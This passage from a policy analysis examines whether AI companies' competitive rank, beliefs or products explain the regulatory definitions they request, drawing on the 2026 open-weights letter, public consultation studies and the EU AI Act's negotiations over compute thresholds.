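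The debate over open weights allows this view to be tested on many more companies. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Nvidia's copy lists Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and IBM among the original signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and said these closed-model leaders "would gain most from a crackdown".

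That interpretation held for about a weekend, until Google and OpenAI signed, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not one of them.

Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a related distinction between conglomerates such as Google, for which models are one business among many, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their models. This distinction fits Google's signature but not OpenAI's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) fits better because it describes OpenAI more precisely, as a company that sells access to its best models and releases the weights of some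 others.

Signing also didn't commit anyone to a definition of a dangerous model. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and opposed a ban. OpenAI's signature is therefore decent evidence that not all leaders want to outlaw open weights, but poor evidence of which threshold OpenAI prefers.

### What companies ask of whom

The definition a company asks for also depends on whether the legislature or agency it is dealing with is hostile or friendly. If a hostile legislature is about to pass a strict law, a company may propose a narrow definition to limit the law's reach, even if it would rather have no law. With a friendly agency, the same company may prefer a broad definition that officials can adjust, because it expects them to apply it sensibly. Anthropic's framework includes provisions suited to each situation. The agency could revise who is covered,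 but the framework's options for preventing overreach include letting the agency act only on listed violations, or only through a court.

OpenAI has openly asked for different things from different governments. Lehane prefers that Congress, not the states, require independent technical assessments, but he endorsed a California bill to designate qualified assessors because Congress hadn't acted. He hopes that states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic's support for SB 53 was likewise a second choice, so neither company's state endorsement shows its ideal definition.

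Comparing requests made to the same audience at about the same time is therefore safer. OpenAI and Anthropic published federal proposals eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that they differed sharply on the power to block a model's release, which OpenAI's proposal denied to its outside evaluator and Anthropic's gave to the government, along with the power to reverse a release. The companies were close in capability and sold similar products, so rank and setting explain little of this difference. However, the difference is about what happens to a covered model, not which models the rules cover.

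### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Leaders usually see dangerous capabilities first. Anthropic could study Mythos before its competitors could, so its position may have changed its beliefs without any wish to hurt anyone. In that case, an actor's position would predict its definition because it affects what evidence the actor has seen. Followers' later behavior can partly test this explanation. Once a leader has published its evidence, followers who disagreed mainly because they lacked information should move towards the leader's definition within months. Followers who were protecting their own interests would have no such reason to move.

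Beliefs may also have helped determine which companies lead in AI. In 2015, anyone who thought AI could threaten humanity also had to think it could become extraordinarily powerful, which was a good reason to start building it early. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies are not independent examples. If both ask for rules on the most capable models, this may reflect the views of one group of people more than the companies' lead in capability.

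Rank and product also overlap, since most developers behind the frontier release open weights. Suppose ten followers all release their weights and oppose a rule on open weights, while three leaders all keep their weights closed and support it. Rank and product then predict each company's position equally well, and adding ten more followers of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two explanations apart. One leader that releases weights, or one follower that doesn't, would be more informative, which is why OpenAI's mixed business is useful.

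A single company can have mixed motives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Meta's support for open weights as ideological, while *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes it as commercial as much as safety-driven. Self-interest can also shape sincere beliefs. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Amodei is admirably thoughtful, but his financial stake in Anthropic may "directly or indirectly" alter his views on policy. Proof of his sincerity would not show that he would have said the same things if he led a struggling company that trailed its competitors.

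The table gives each explanation's predictions on five tests. "Competitive interest" means only an interest in gaining on rivals, and "product and setting" covers what a company sells and whom it is addressing. The most informative tests are whether equally capable firms disagree, because their rank is roughly constant, and whether a company's definition changes after its rank shifts, because rank then varies within a single company. The other three are easier to run, but the explanations' predictions are more likely to overlap.

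| Test | Competitive interest | Belief | Product and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences across many actors | Followers want thresholds above their own largest models; leaders want thresholds low enough to cover close followers | Actors who see the same danger want similar definitions, whatever their rank | Actors with similar products want similar definitions, whatever their rank |
| Support for rules that bind oneself | Only if the rule weakens rivals enough to repay its cost, or saves money elsewhere | Yes, even if the duties are new and expensive and close rivals are exempt | Yes, if the duties suit the product or the likely alternative is a worse law |
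| Disagreement among equally capable firms | Little, unless their finances or closest rivals differ | Yes, if their leaders disagree about the danger | Yes, if they sell different things or are addressing different governments |
| Change after a gain or loss of rank | The preferred threshold soon moves with the company's rank | The focus on the most capable models stays; details change with new evidence of danger | No change until the product or the political setting changes |
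| Which harms are named | Harms that come mainly from rivals' products | Harms the actor has long warned about, including those from its own models | Harms that the actor's product seldom causes, or that customers or other suppliers would have to manage |

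## What submissions to public consultations show

Governments planning AI rules often hold public consultations, in which they publish their ideas and invite comments. Companies, campaign groups and private citizens all write to the same officials about the same proposal at about the same time, so consultations are a good place to look for differences among them. Researchers have analyzed several consultations, but they have learned much more about how businesses differ from other groups than about how leading companies differ from lagging ones.

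### The European consultation of 2020

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses answers to a consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The Commission received 1,216 contributions, and the study kept 505 after excluding those from private citizens, organizations outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity. Of these, 201 came from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

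The Commission had asked respondents to rate items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Six were concerns about AI, for instance that it may endanger safety or lead to discrimination, and six were possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six to give every respondent one score for concern and one for preferred stringency, then estimated the mean of each score for each type of actor.

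| Type of actor | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less and wanted looser rules. The widest gap on any single requirement was over human oversight, which businesses rated about half a point lower than academics did. But a mean of 4.18 is still high, so the typical business told the Commission that mandatory requirements were important, although saying so did not commit it to anything. The type of actor explained less than a fifth of the variation in either score, so most of the disagreement was among actors of the same type.

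To account for competitive position, Tallberg and colleagues scored the commercial AI sector in each respondent's country from 0 to 10, using 17 indicators such as funding for AI start-ups. They expected businesses from countries with strong AI sectors to be better placed to compete in a single European market, and so to worry less and prefer looser rules. Predicted concern among businesses fell from about 4.1 with the weakest national sector to about 3.8 with the strongest, and preferred stringency fell from about 4.4 to 4.1.

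These are small changes, and the evidence for the second is weaker than for the first. The regression for concern works out as

predicted concern = 4.37 + 0.03 × sector strength − B × (0.30 + 0.06 × sector strength)

where B is 1 for a business and 0 for anyone else. With a sector strength of 0, businesses score 4.07 and others 4.37. With a strength of 10, businesses score 3.77 and others 4.67. The gap therefore grows from 0.3 to 0.9, and only half of the growth comes from businesses becoming less worried. The other half comes from NGOs, academics and the rest becoming more worried. This widening is statistically significant for concern. For stringency, the estimated widening is about the same size but falls short of significance.

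The 52 technology companies and associations in the sample scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, a difference significant only at the 10% level. On stringency, they averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, which are not statistically distinguishable. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may have wanted strict rules because they make regulation predictable. That is possible, but the estimated difference in stringency is so imprecise that they could have wanted rules half a point looser than other businesses did.

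An appendix table comes closest to testing the effect of position, because it estimates the effect of national AI sector strength separately for technology companies and other businesses. Its labels seem to be swapped, since its estimates match the averages in the article's text only when the labels are reversed. With the labels reversed, technology companies' concern about AI falls steeply as sector strength rises, but the rules they asked for don't get clearly weaker. Among other businesses, concern hardly changes, and the strictness of the rules they preferred doesn't clearly change. If competitive interest explained the technology companies' lower concern, it should have affected the rules they asked for at least as much.

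These results are weak evidence about capability position itself. The score ranks countries, so a struggling French start-up and the best laboratory in France get the same number. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, gave its location as Belgium and so counts as Belgian. The consultation also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when nobody was proposing compute thresholds for AI law. None of the twelve items concerns which models the rules should cover, so a company that gave human oversight a 5 could still have wanted a definition that exempted all its products.

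Lake studied the same consultation through the position papers that respondents attached, so his thesis adds a second method but draws on the same pool of respondents. He wrote rules that matched sentences to themes such as innovation or fundamental rights, then used an algorithm to group 326 papers by how much they emphasized each theme. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the cluster most concerned with proportionality and legal certainty. But the largest cluster, which focused on standards and risk assessment, included papers from companies, academics, NGOs and public authorities. Businesses also wrote about one in seven of the papers in the cluster focused on rights. This fits the finding that an actor's type explains only a small part of its views.

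Lake also compared the clusters with the Commission's 2020 White Paper and with the final AI Act. The industry and innovation clusters showed the largest drop in similarity from the first document to the second. He attributes this to legal drafting, which favors claims that officials can turn into enforceable duties. The drop is only weak evidence that business didn't simply get its way, because a company can write at length about innovation and still be content with a law that barely mentions it. His rules also caught only about 9% of sentences, and his algorithm assigned every paper to a cluster, however poorly it fitted. The design is ambitious for a master's thesis, but it gives better evidence that companies disagreed than of whose views prevailed in the Act.

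### Ten thousand comments on the American AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort them. The model assigned each commenter to Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from civil society, which covered individuals, non-profits and companies outside technology.

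Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions themselves. These matter more here than the totals, because they connect named companies to particular requests.

| Commenter | Worldviews in the paper | Some of what it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accelerationist | Federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws |
| Google | Accelerationist; responsible AI | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; rules in proportion to the risk of each use |
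| Anthropic | Safety; national security | Required testing for national security risks; export restrictions on some model weights |
| Meta | Accelerationist; open AI | Preemption; no export controls on open weights |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI; national security | More resources for the federal standards agency; use of American models in defense |
| IBM | Responsible AI; open AI | Voluntary impact assessments; controls on the riskiest uses |
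| Andreessen Horowitz | Accelerationist | Preemption; punishment for misuse in place of rules on developers |

Capability rank poorly predicts what the large companies asked for in this consultation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all at or near the front in March 2025, when they wrote to the same office, but OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy" while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to require tests. OpenAI also shares its label with Meta and Amazon, whose models were behind its own.

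What a company sells predicts its position somewhat better than its size does. IBM wanted controls on particular uses of AI, as its representative had told the Senate two years earlier. Among the smaller technology companies, CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity, wrote about attackers who use AI. Snowflake, a data company, wanted the government to release more datasets. Workday and ServiceNow, which sell software to large employers, supported voluntary standards much as Microsoft and IBM did. The smaller companies therefore shared no position that distinguished them from large ones.

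The venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz objected to "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses", which is probably the closest any of these quoted comments comes to a view on compute thresholds. This opposition fits the prediction that investors in followers will resist rules on models, though a firm thinking only of its start-ups could have asked for a high threshold that exempted them and burdened OpenAI and Google. Andreessen Horowitz instead preferred to punish people who misuse AI, whatever model they use.

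The large companies and the investors both asked for preemption. Carvão and colleagues think the large companies wanted certainty as they expand, while the investors wanted to keep entry cheap for start-ups. Since both leaders and followers asked for it, support for preemption is nearly useless as a sign of a company's capability position.

### Anthropic as the exception

Carvão and colleagues found little advocacy for safety in the industry's comments and describe Anthropic as a notable exception. They also class Intel as a safety advocate, but mainly because it wanted security features built into hardware. Anthropic made its request for testing conditional, saying that "developers like Anthropic" should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them.

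A company proposing a duty that names itself fits what the belief explanation predicts, but the export restrictions are more ambiguous. A developer can't publish a model's weights for the whole world and also keep them from certain countries, so restrictions on powerful weights would burden Meta far more than Anthropic. This matches the earlier prediction that companies with closed models will be more willing to describe open weights as a risk. But OpenAI's leading models were closed too, and it called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice", so selling closed models evidently isn't enough to make a company ask for restrictions. One company's comment also can't show whether its beliefs or its interests came first.

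### How far to trust the labels

Carvão and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of commenter and about 85% of the time on worldviews. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but both models could be making the same mistakes. The researchers corrected some errors by hand and refined their instructions after the comparison, but they don't report how often the final labels matched those of human readers.

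One instruction probably distorted the results. Carvão and colleagues told the model to count a comment as hawkish on national security if it emphasized American leadership in international competition. But the White House had asked for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD, the federal computing research program that published the responses. The model was therefore likely to count commenters as hawkish just for answering the question. The categories also overlap, which is why Google appears under two of them in the table. More importantly, the categories describe worldviews, and people who share a worldview can define risk differently. For example, one accelerationist might accept a threshold of 10^26 FLOP while another rejects thresholds altogether.

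Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analyzed the same letters using topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The finished Action Plan covered mainly the private sector's topics, such as security and development. Letters for and against preemption have the same topic, so a match in topics doesn't show that companies got what they asked for. The administration had also announced its aim of dominance with few regulatory burdens before anyone commented, so its interests may just have coincided with industry's.

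### Who supplies the evidence

Companies could also shape a definition by controlling the evidence officials see, as some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They began with 13,698 comments on AI and kept 2,664, mainly by dropping those under two pages. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited.

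Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Commenters of every kind also cited their own work. About half of business comments included such citations, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. But 38 of the 779 commenters supplied 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

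This is decent evidence that businesses in general aren't sending regulators large amounts of research through public comments. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because the business category includes any company that commented on AI, and Tran and colleagues don't separate the few that build frontier models. The number of citations is also a poor measure of control over information, since a developer that has tested an unreleased model may know more than anyone else about its dangers but have nothing published to cite. Companies can also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

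Tran and colleagues go further and describe businesses as "issue advocates" who narrow the choices before regulators, and civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen them. Their data don't support this very well, because the researchers didn't record which policies any comment favored, and a campaign group can cite many varied sources in support of a single demand.

### The missing dataset

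None of these researchers recorded both a company's rank and the definition it requested. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on general-purpose AI covered definitions, but a proper test would need both pieces of information from many consultations. Most of the raw material is public. NITRD hosts the full text of the Action Plan comments, and Carvão and colleagues have released their labels, which would at least help a researcher find the companies.

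Each row of the dataset would be one request, made by one actor to one government on one date. A coder would record the compute threshold the actor asked for, any revenue or spending test, the harms it named and how it wanted the law to treat open weights. Many comments will contain no number, so the coder should distinguish an actor that rejects all thresholds from one that never mentions them. A company that wrote only about power lines for data centers, for example, hasn't taken a position on thresholds.

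The coder would measure rank by benchmark scores and release lag on the date of the request, and record separately what the company sells. Where possible, evidence of the company's beliefs should date from before it had a position to protect. Ideally two people would code each request with the company's name removed, so that nobody reads concern for safety into a comment because Anthropic wrote it. A language model could do the first pass if someone checks it against human coding, as Tran and colleagues did for their citations using 101 hand-annotated comments.

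For actors that named a threshold, a simple model would be

log₁₀(requested threshold) = a + b × lag + c × product + d × prior belief + consultation effect

The model uses the logarithm of the threshold because the thresholds in dispute differ by factors of ten. Lag is the number of months behind the front, and the consultation effect accounts for whatever is common to everyone who responded to the same consultation. If companies a year behind typically asked for thresholds ten times higher than leaders did, with the other factors equal, b would be 1/12, or about 0.08. If b were near zero once the model included product and belief, rank would add little to what those already predict. The researcher should state the expected direction in advance.

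Submissions show that capability rank predicts a company's preferred threshold only if the requested threshold varies with rank. Counting the companies that ask for a threshold above their own largest model doesn't test this. If every company asked for 10^26 FLOP, those with smaller models would be requesting their own exemption and those with larger models would be volunteering for regulation, even though rank had not affected any request.

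The main difficulty is the small number of companies. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments on the American government's 2024 consultation about open-weight models, and only 30 came from firms. With 30 firms, the correlation between rank and requested threshold would have to be about 0.5 for a study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. With ten developers it would have to be nearly 0.8. Some submissions are also unavailable. The Australian government, for example, published only 447 of the 510 submissions to its 2023 consultation on AI.

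Pooling several consultations would help, but less than the number of comments suggests, because eight comments from each of ten companies still give a sample of only ten companies. The repeated comments would be more useful for checking whether a company's preferred threshold changes after its capability rank changes.

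## Who wanted which definition of general-purpose AI in the EU

EU negotiators wrote at least six drafts of the rules on general-purpose AI between November 2021 and December 2023, and for most of them there is some record of which companies and governments wanted changes. Two accounts cover much of that record. For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, drew on lobbying papers it had obtained through freedom of information requests. In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) follows the negotiations from June 2022 and tries to explain how they ended.

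### The fight over the high-risk class

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk" and subject to heavy requirements. This approach fit poorly with models that had no particular purpose. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council (where national governments negotiate), proposed to exclude such models unless somebody gave them a purpose the Act covered. France took over the presidency in 2022 and reversed this. Under its June 2022 draft, a general-purpose system that could serve high-risk uses had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, unless its provider ruled out every such use in the instructions.

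The American companies with the leading models objected. Google told the Commission in mid-2022 that it would accept duties to document its models and inform its customers, but wanted the law to cover only systems meant for high-risk uses. That November, Microsoft and 22 other companies and research organizations asked the Council to drop the separate chapter on general-purpose AI. OpenAI made a similar case in a white paper that Time reported on in June 2023. According to Wang, OpenAI described the overall risk of general-purpose AI as low, said it could police high-risk uses itself, and asked for wider exemptions.

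OpenAI's request can be reconciled with the licenses that Altman had suggested to the Senate in May 2023. Licensing above a high capability threshold might apply only to future models, while the high-risk class would have covered products that OpenAI was already selling. Later that month, Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

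These requests would have moved the duties from developers to deployers, the businesses that put a model to a particular use. They weren't attempts to raise rivals' costs, because they would have exempted every smaller developer along with the leaders, Google and OpenAI, and deployers are mostly developers' customers.

European industry groups asked for much the same thing, although no European developer was among the leaders. Wang cites a September 2022 letter in which French, Greek and Czech technology associations asked the EU to move duties from developers to deployers. However, he attributes the letter in a footnote to the Business Software Alliance, which he elsewhere describes as consisting mainly of large American companies, so it is poor evidence that European followers reached the leaders' view independently. The research center AI Sweden is a better example because it made a similar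 request separately, arguing that duties on developers could hurt small firms.

In December 2022 the Council kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the Commission to decide later which high-risk duties would apply. The European Parliament wanted to go further, especially after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 its lead negotiators proposed that systems able to write complex text without human oversight should count as high-risk. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any 2023 month that Corporate Europe Observatory examined.

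The Parliament's final position, in June, dropped the high-risk label and introduced the category "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have had to show how they identified and reduced foreseeable risks. For models that generate content, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Parliament set no compute threshold and did not exempt open-source foundation models, so a start-up that gave its model away would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

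Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a success for the lobbyists because general-purpose models were not classified as high-risk. Wang considers it a defeat because the Parliament had added duties and removed exemptions. Both have a point, and the mixed result matters for Wang's larger argument, since he sets out to explain why American lobbying failed and European lobbying succeeded.

### France, Germany and Italy object

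From June to December 2023, the Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated a common text. The leading companies mostly stopped opposing all rules on models and asked instead that the rules cover fewer models. In September Google wanted the law to cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". On 13 October Microsoft asked for a separate tier of advanced models. According to Wang, Microsoft proposed to define this tier by training compute, which is the earliest request for a compute threshold in either account. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject such a tier.

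Compared with the Parliament's text, Microsoft's request would have exempted its smaller rivals but not Microsoft itself, so it is difficult to explain as an attack on competitors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Microsoft may have thought a narrow law was the best it could get, or it may have wanted smaller developers to thrive because many of them rent its computers.

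By then Europe had its own developers to protect. Mistral, a French start-up founded in spring 2023, had 18 employees and €105 million in funding. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Wang notes that O had supported stronger AI regulation while in office, but he now argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted regulators to concentrate on the most powerful models and opposed a duty to disclose training data. The German start-up Aleph Alpha wanted the rules to cover applications but not the underlying models. It met members of the German government at least 12 times between June and November 2023, including one meeting with the chancellor.

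In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments rejected any binding rules on foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, and wanted developers to publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model. The Next Web (2023) reported that they feared binding rules would hold back innovation and their domestic businesses. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the dispute, and for a few weeks the whole Act seemed as though it might fail.

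The three governments asked to exempt everybody, including the American companies that Mistral was trying to catch. A follower that thought only about its rivals would have asked for a threshold somewhere near 10^25 FLOP, which would have bound OpenAI and spared Mistral. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula, Mistral would have had to train it on roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more text than anyone was using. The governments may have expected Mistral to outgrow any threshold, or they may have been thinking of the many European businesses that build on American models. The request could also have been an opening position in the negotiations.

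France's conduct is still some of the better evidence that capability position matters. France presided over the strict draft of June 2022, before Mistral existed, and led the opposition to binding rules 17 months later. But a country holding the presidency is supposed to broker a deal among all the governments, so the 2022 draft may not have been what France wanted.

### How the threshold fell to 10^25

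The 10^26 threshold first appeared in the negotiations in a compromise text of 20 November 2023, according to Wang. Spain, which then held the presidency, used it again on 28 November in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Eight days later, a new draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the threshold to 10^25.

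| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption from compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| Presumption from reach | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers of general-purpose models | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | The same, plus adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave) and energy reporting |
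| Open-source models | Governments asked whether they could accept an exemption | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

The number of business users remained, but only as one of the criteria officials can use to designate a model that falls below the threshold, according to a press report summarized in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

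Wang counts the 10^25 threshold as a concession to industry because it excluded every model of the time except GPT-4. It was a concession compared with the Parliament's text, but it was stricter than the draft of 28 November, whose threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no models. In the eight days after that draft, the top tier expanded to include GPT-4 and its duties became heavier, while developers below it no longer had to evaluate their models. Mistral published its weights, so it would have had little left to do beyond respecting copyright and summarizing its training data.

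This is close to the definition a follower should want if it cares about its rivals. It also resembles Mensch's request more than his government's. But neither account shows who pushed the number down. The Parliament had wanted strict rules all along, so it had as much reason to lower the number as any competitor of OpenAI.

In both drafts, the top tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which means that they can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models. The compute threshold is only a proxy for this test. The European definition therefore depends partly on a developer's capability position. A developer at the front is covered almost by definition, while one that has fallen well behind could argue for leaving the tier even if its model hasn't changed. It would have to make that argument to the Commission, which providers must notify within two weeks of crossing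 the threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

### Did Europe's small firms win?

Wang thinks Mistral and Aleph Alpha did much to bring about the compromise. He considers whether better access to governments, a better message or more credibility explains why these two small firms succeeded where Google and Microsoft had not.

He rejects the companies' message as an explanation, because both groups told officials that strict rules would make Europe less competitive. As evidence that their access differed, he cites the start-ups' meetings with heads of government and the few records he found of American companies lobbying national governments directly. This overstates the difference, because Corporate Europe Observatory's documents came from the Swedish government, to which Google, Microsoft and Meta had all sent detailed proposals, with Meta's running to 134 pages. The start-ups' advantage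 was that heads of government would meet them, and probably also that those leaders wanted them to succeed.

Wang suggests that officials trusted the start-ups more because they competed with large American companies and represented European technology. He admits that his evidence is indirect. He interviewed no officials, and a minister who repeats a start-up's argument may have already believed it.

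Wang argues that the negotiators disagreed about what counts as a risk. European officials worried about harm from general-purpose AI and about depending on foreigners for it. A briefing for the Commission's meeting with Mistral in July 2023 put the American share of foundation models at 73% and the Chinese share at 15%. To someone with both worries, strict duties on Mistral would reduce the risk of harm but increase the risk of dependence. Wang adds that the start-ups shared the officials' concern for technological sovereignty, which made the start-ups' definition of risk easier to accept.

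If he is right, a government that has fallen behind can sincerely prefer a narrow definition, because it considers being behind one of the dangers. This makes belief and competitive interest even harder to separate as explanations for states' preferences than for companies'.

The claim that small firms won is less convincing. They and their governments had asked for no binding rules on models, and got binding rules in two tiers. Much of what they did get, such as lighter duties for less capable models, Microsoft had also requested. Time was short as well, because Spain's presidency was about to end and a European election was due in June 2024, so three large governments could have extracted concessions without any help from start-ups. (Wang also describes the FLOP threshold as a rate per second, an error that doesn't affect his argument.)

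### An unsigned submission

The Act left many details open, including how to count compute. In April 2025 the Commission began consulting on guidelines to make the rules for general-purpose models clearer and easier to apply (FIZ Karlsruhe, *Regulation of universal AI models*, 2025).

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which answers one of the consultation's questions, is in the German parliament's lobby register under the number SG2506230035. It names no author. The register's own entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists it among the submissions of Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025. Microsoft may not have written the text, since companies sometimes forward a trade association's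 paper. But it put the requests to a government as part of its own lobbying, so it is fair to treat them as Microsoft's.

In mid-2025, Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's frontier models and hosted many other companies' models on its cloud, but its own published models were small. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

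Microsoft wanted the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 quickly, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered less capable models than legislators had intended. Microsoft's Phi-4 was already more than ten times below that threshold, so among Microsoft's own models, raising it would have helped only larger ones the company might build later. The change would have immediately helped developers with models between the two thresholds, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft sold access to some of those models, so it had a commercial reason to want them lightly regulated, but it was also asking for relief for a competitor.

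Microsoft called direct evaluations of capability the best measure and wanted them as an "optional alternative" to compute. If providers could choose, each would presumably pick whichever test exempted it. Microsoft also wanted a looser comparison for modified versions of models that already have systemic risk. Under the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a provider could avoid repeating the safety work for a modified model only if, among other conditions, the model scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft suggested six categories of capability and thought it should be enough to score no higher in a majority of the relevant ones. A model that had become much better at software engineering and at acting autonomously, but no better in the other four categories, would then have met this condition, even though those two skills matter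 a great deal for cyberattacks. The draft's other conditions might still have disqualified it, since they excluded, for instance, modifications meant to increase general capabilities.

The Commission had suggested adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a small company then adapts it with another 2 × 10^23. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, so the small company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk after adding only 2% to the compute. Microsoft asked the Commission to drop this rule. It noted that the small company may not know how much compute went into the original, and might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. These are good arguments, though dropping the rule would mostly benefit companies that adapt models, many of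 them presumably Microsoft's customers.

Microsoft also wanted to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models). This position fits its own products more closely, because Microsoft relies heavily on synthetic data to train its Phi models.

According to the submission, Llama 4 should not count as open source because Meta's license does not meet the Act's definition, while standard licenses such as MIT and Apache do. This is the only request aimed at a named competitor's product. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual formula. That is below the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta's duties for the model depended heavily on whether it counted as open source. Microsoft released Phi-4 under the MIT license, so its own model would keep the open-source exemption.

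Microsoft still had a respectable legal argument that Meta's license did not qualify for the exemption. The December 2023 draft reserved the exemption for licenses that allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution", while Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission to use its models. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta.

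Microsoft asked the Commission to make the original developer responsible for compliance when a model runs on someone else's platform. It also wanted paid hosting not to count as "monetization", which can disqualify a model from the open-source exemption. Both requests would benefit a cloud company regardless of how advanced its own AI is.

Microsoft's products therefore explain these requests better than its models' capabilities do. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission kept the 10^25 presumption but agreed with Microsoft that a license like Meta's, which restricts use above a certain number of users, does not qualify as open source. That isn't evidence of Microsoft's influence, since the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, had rejected Meta's Llama license long before.

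### The Code of Practice

The Act includes the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but as codes of practice that help companies comply with binding duties, not as codes of conduct that replace those duties. Signing a code gives a provider a recognized way to show that it meets the Act's requirements, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply and show it by other means.

Developers had privileged access to the drafting, as the legislators had planned. Under the December 2023 draft, the Commission's AI Office could invite providers of general-purpose models to help draw up the codes, while civil society groups could "support the process". In practice, independent experts wrote the Code and about a thousand participants could comment on it. The model providers also had their own workshops with the experts, which campaign groups complained about.

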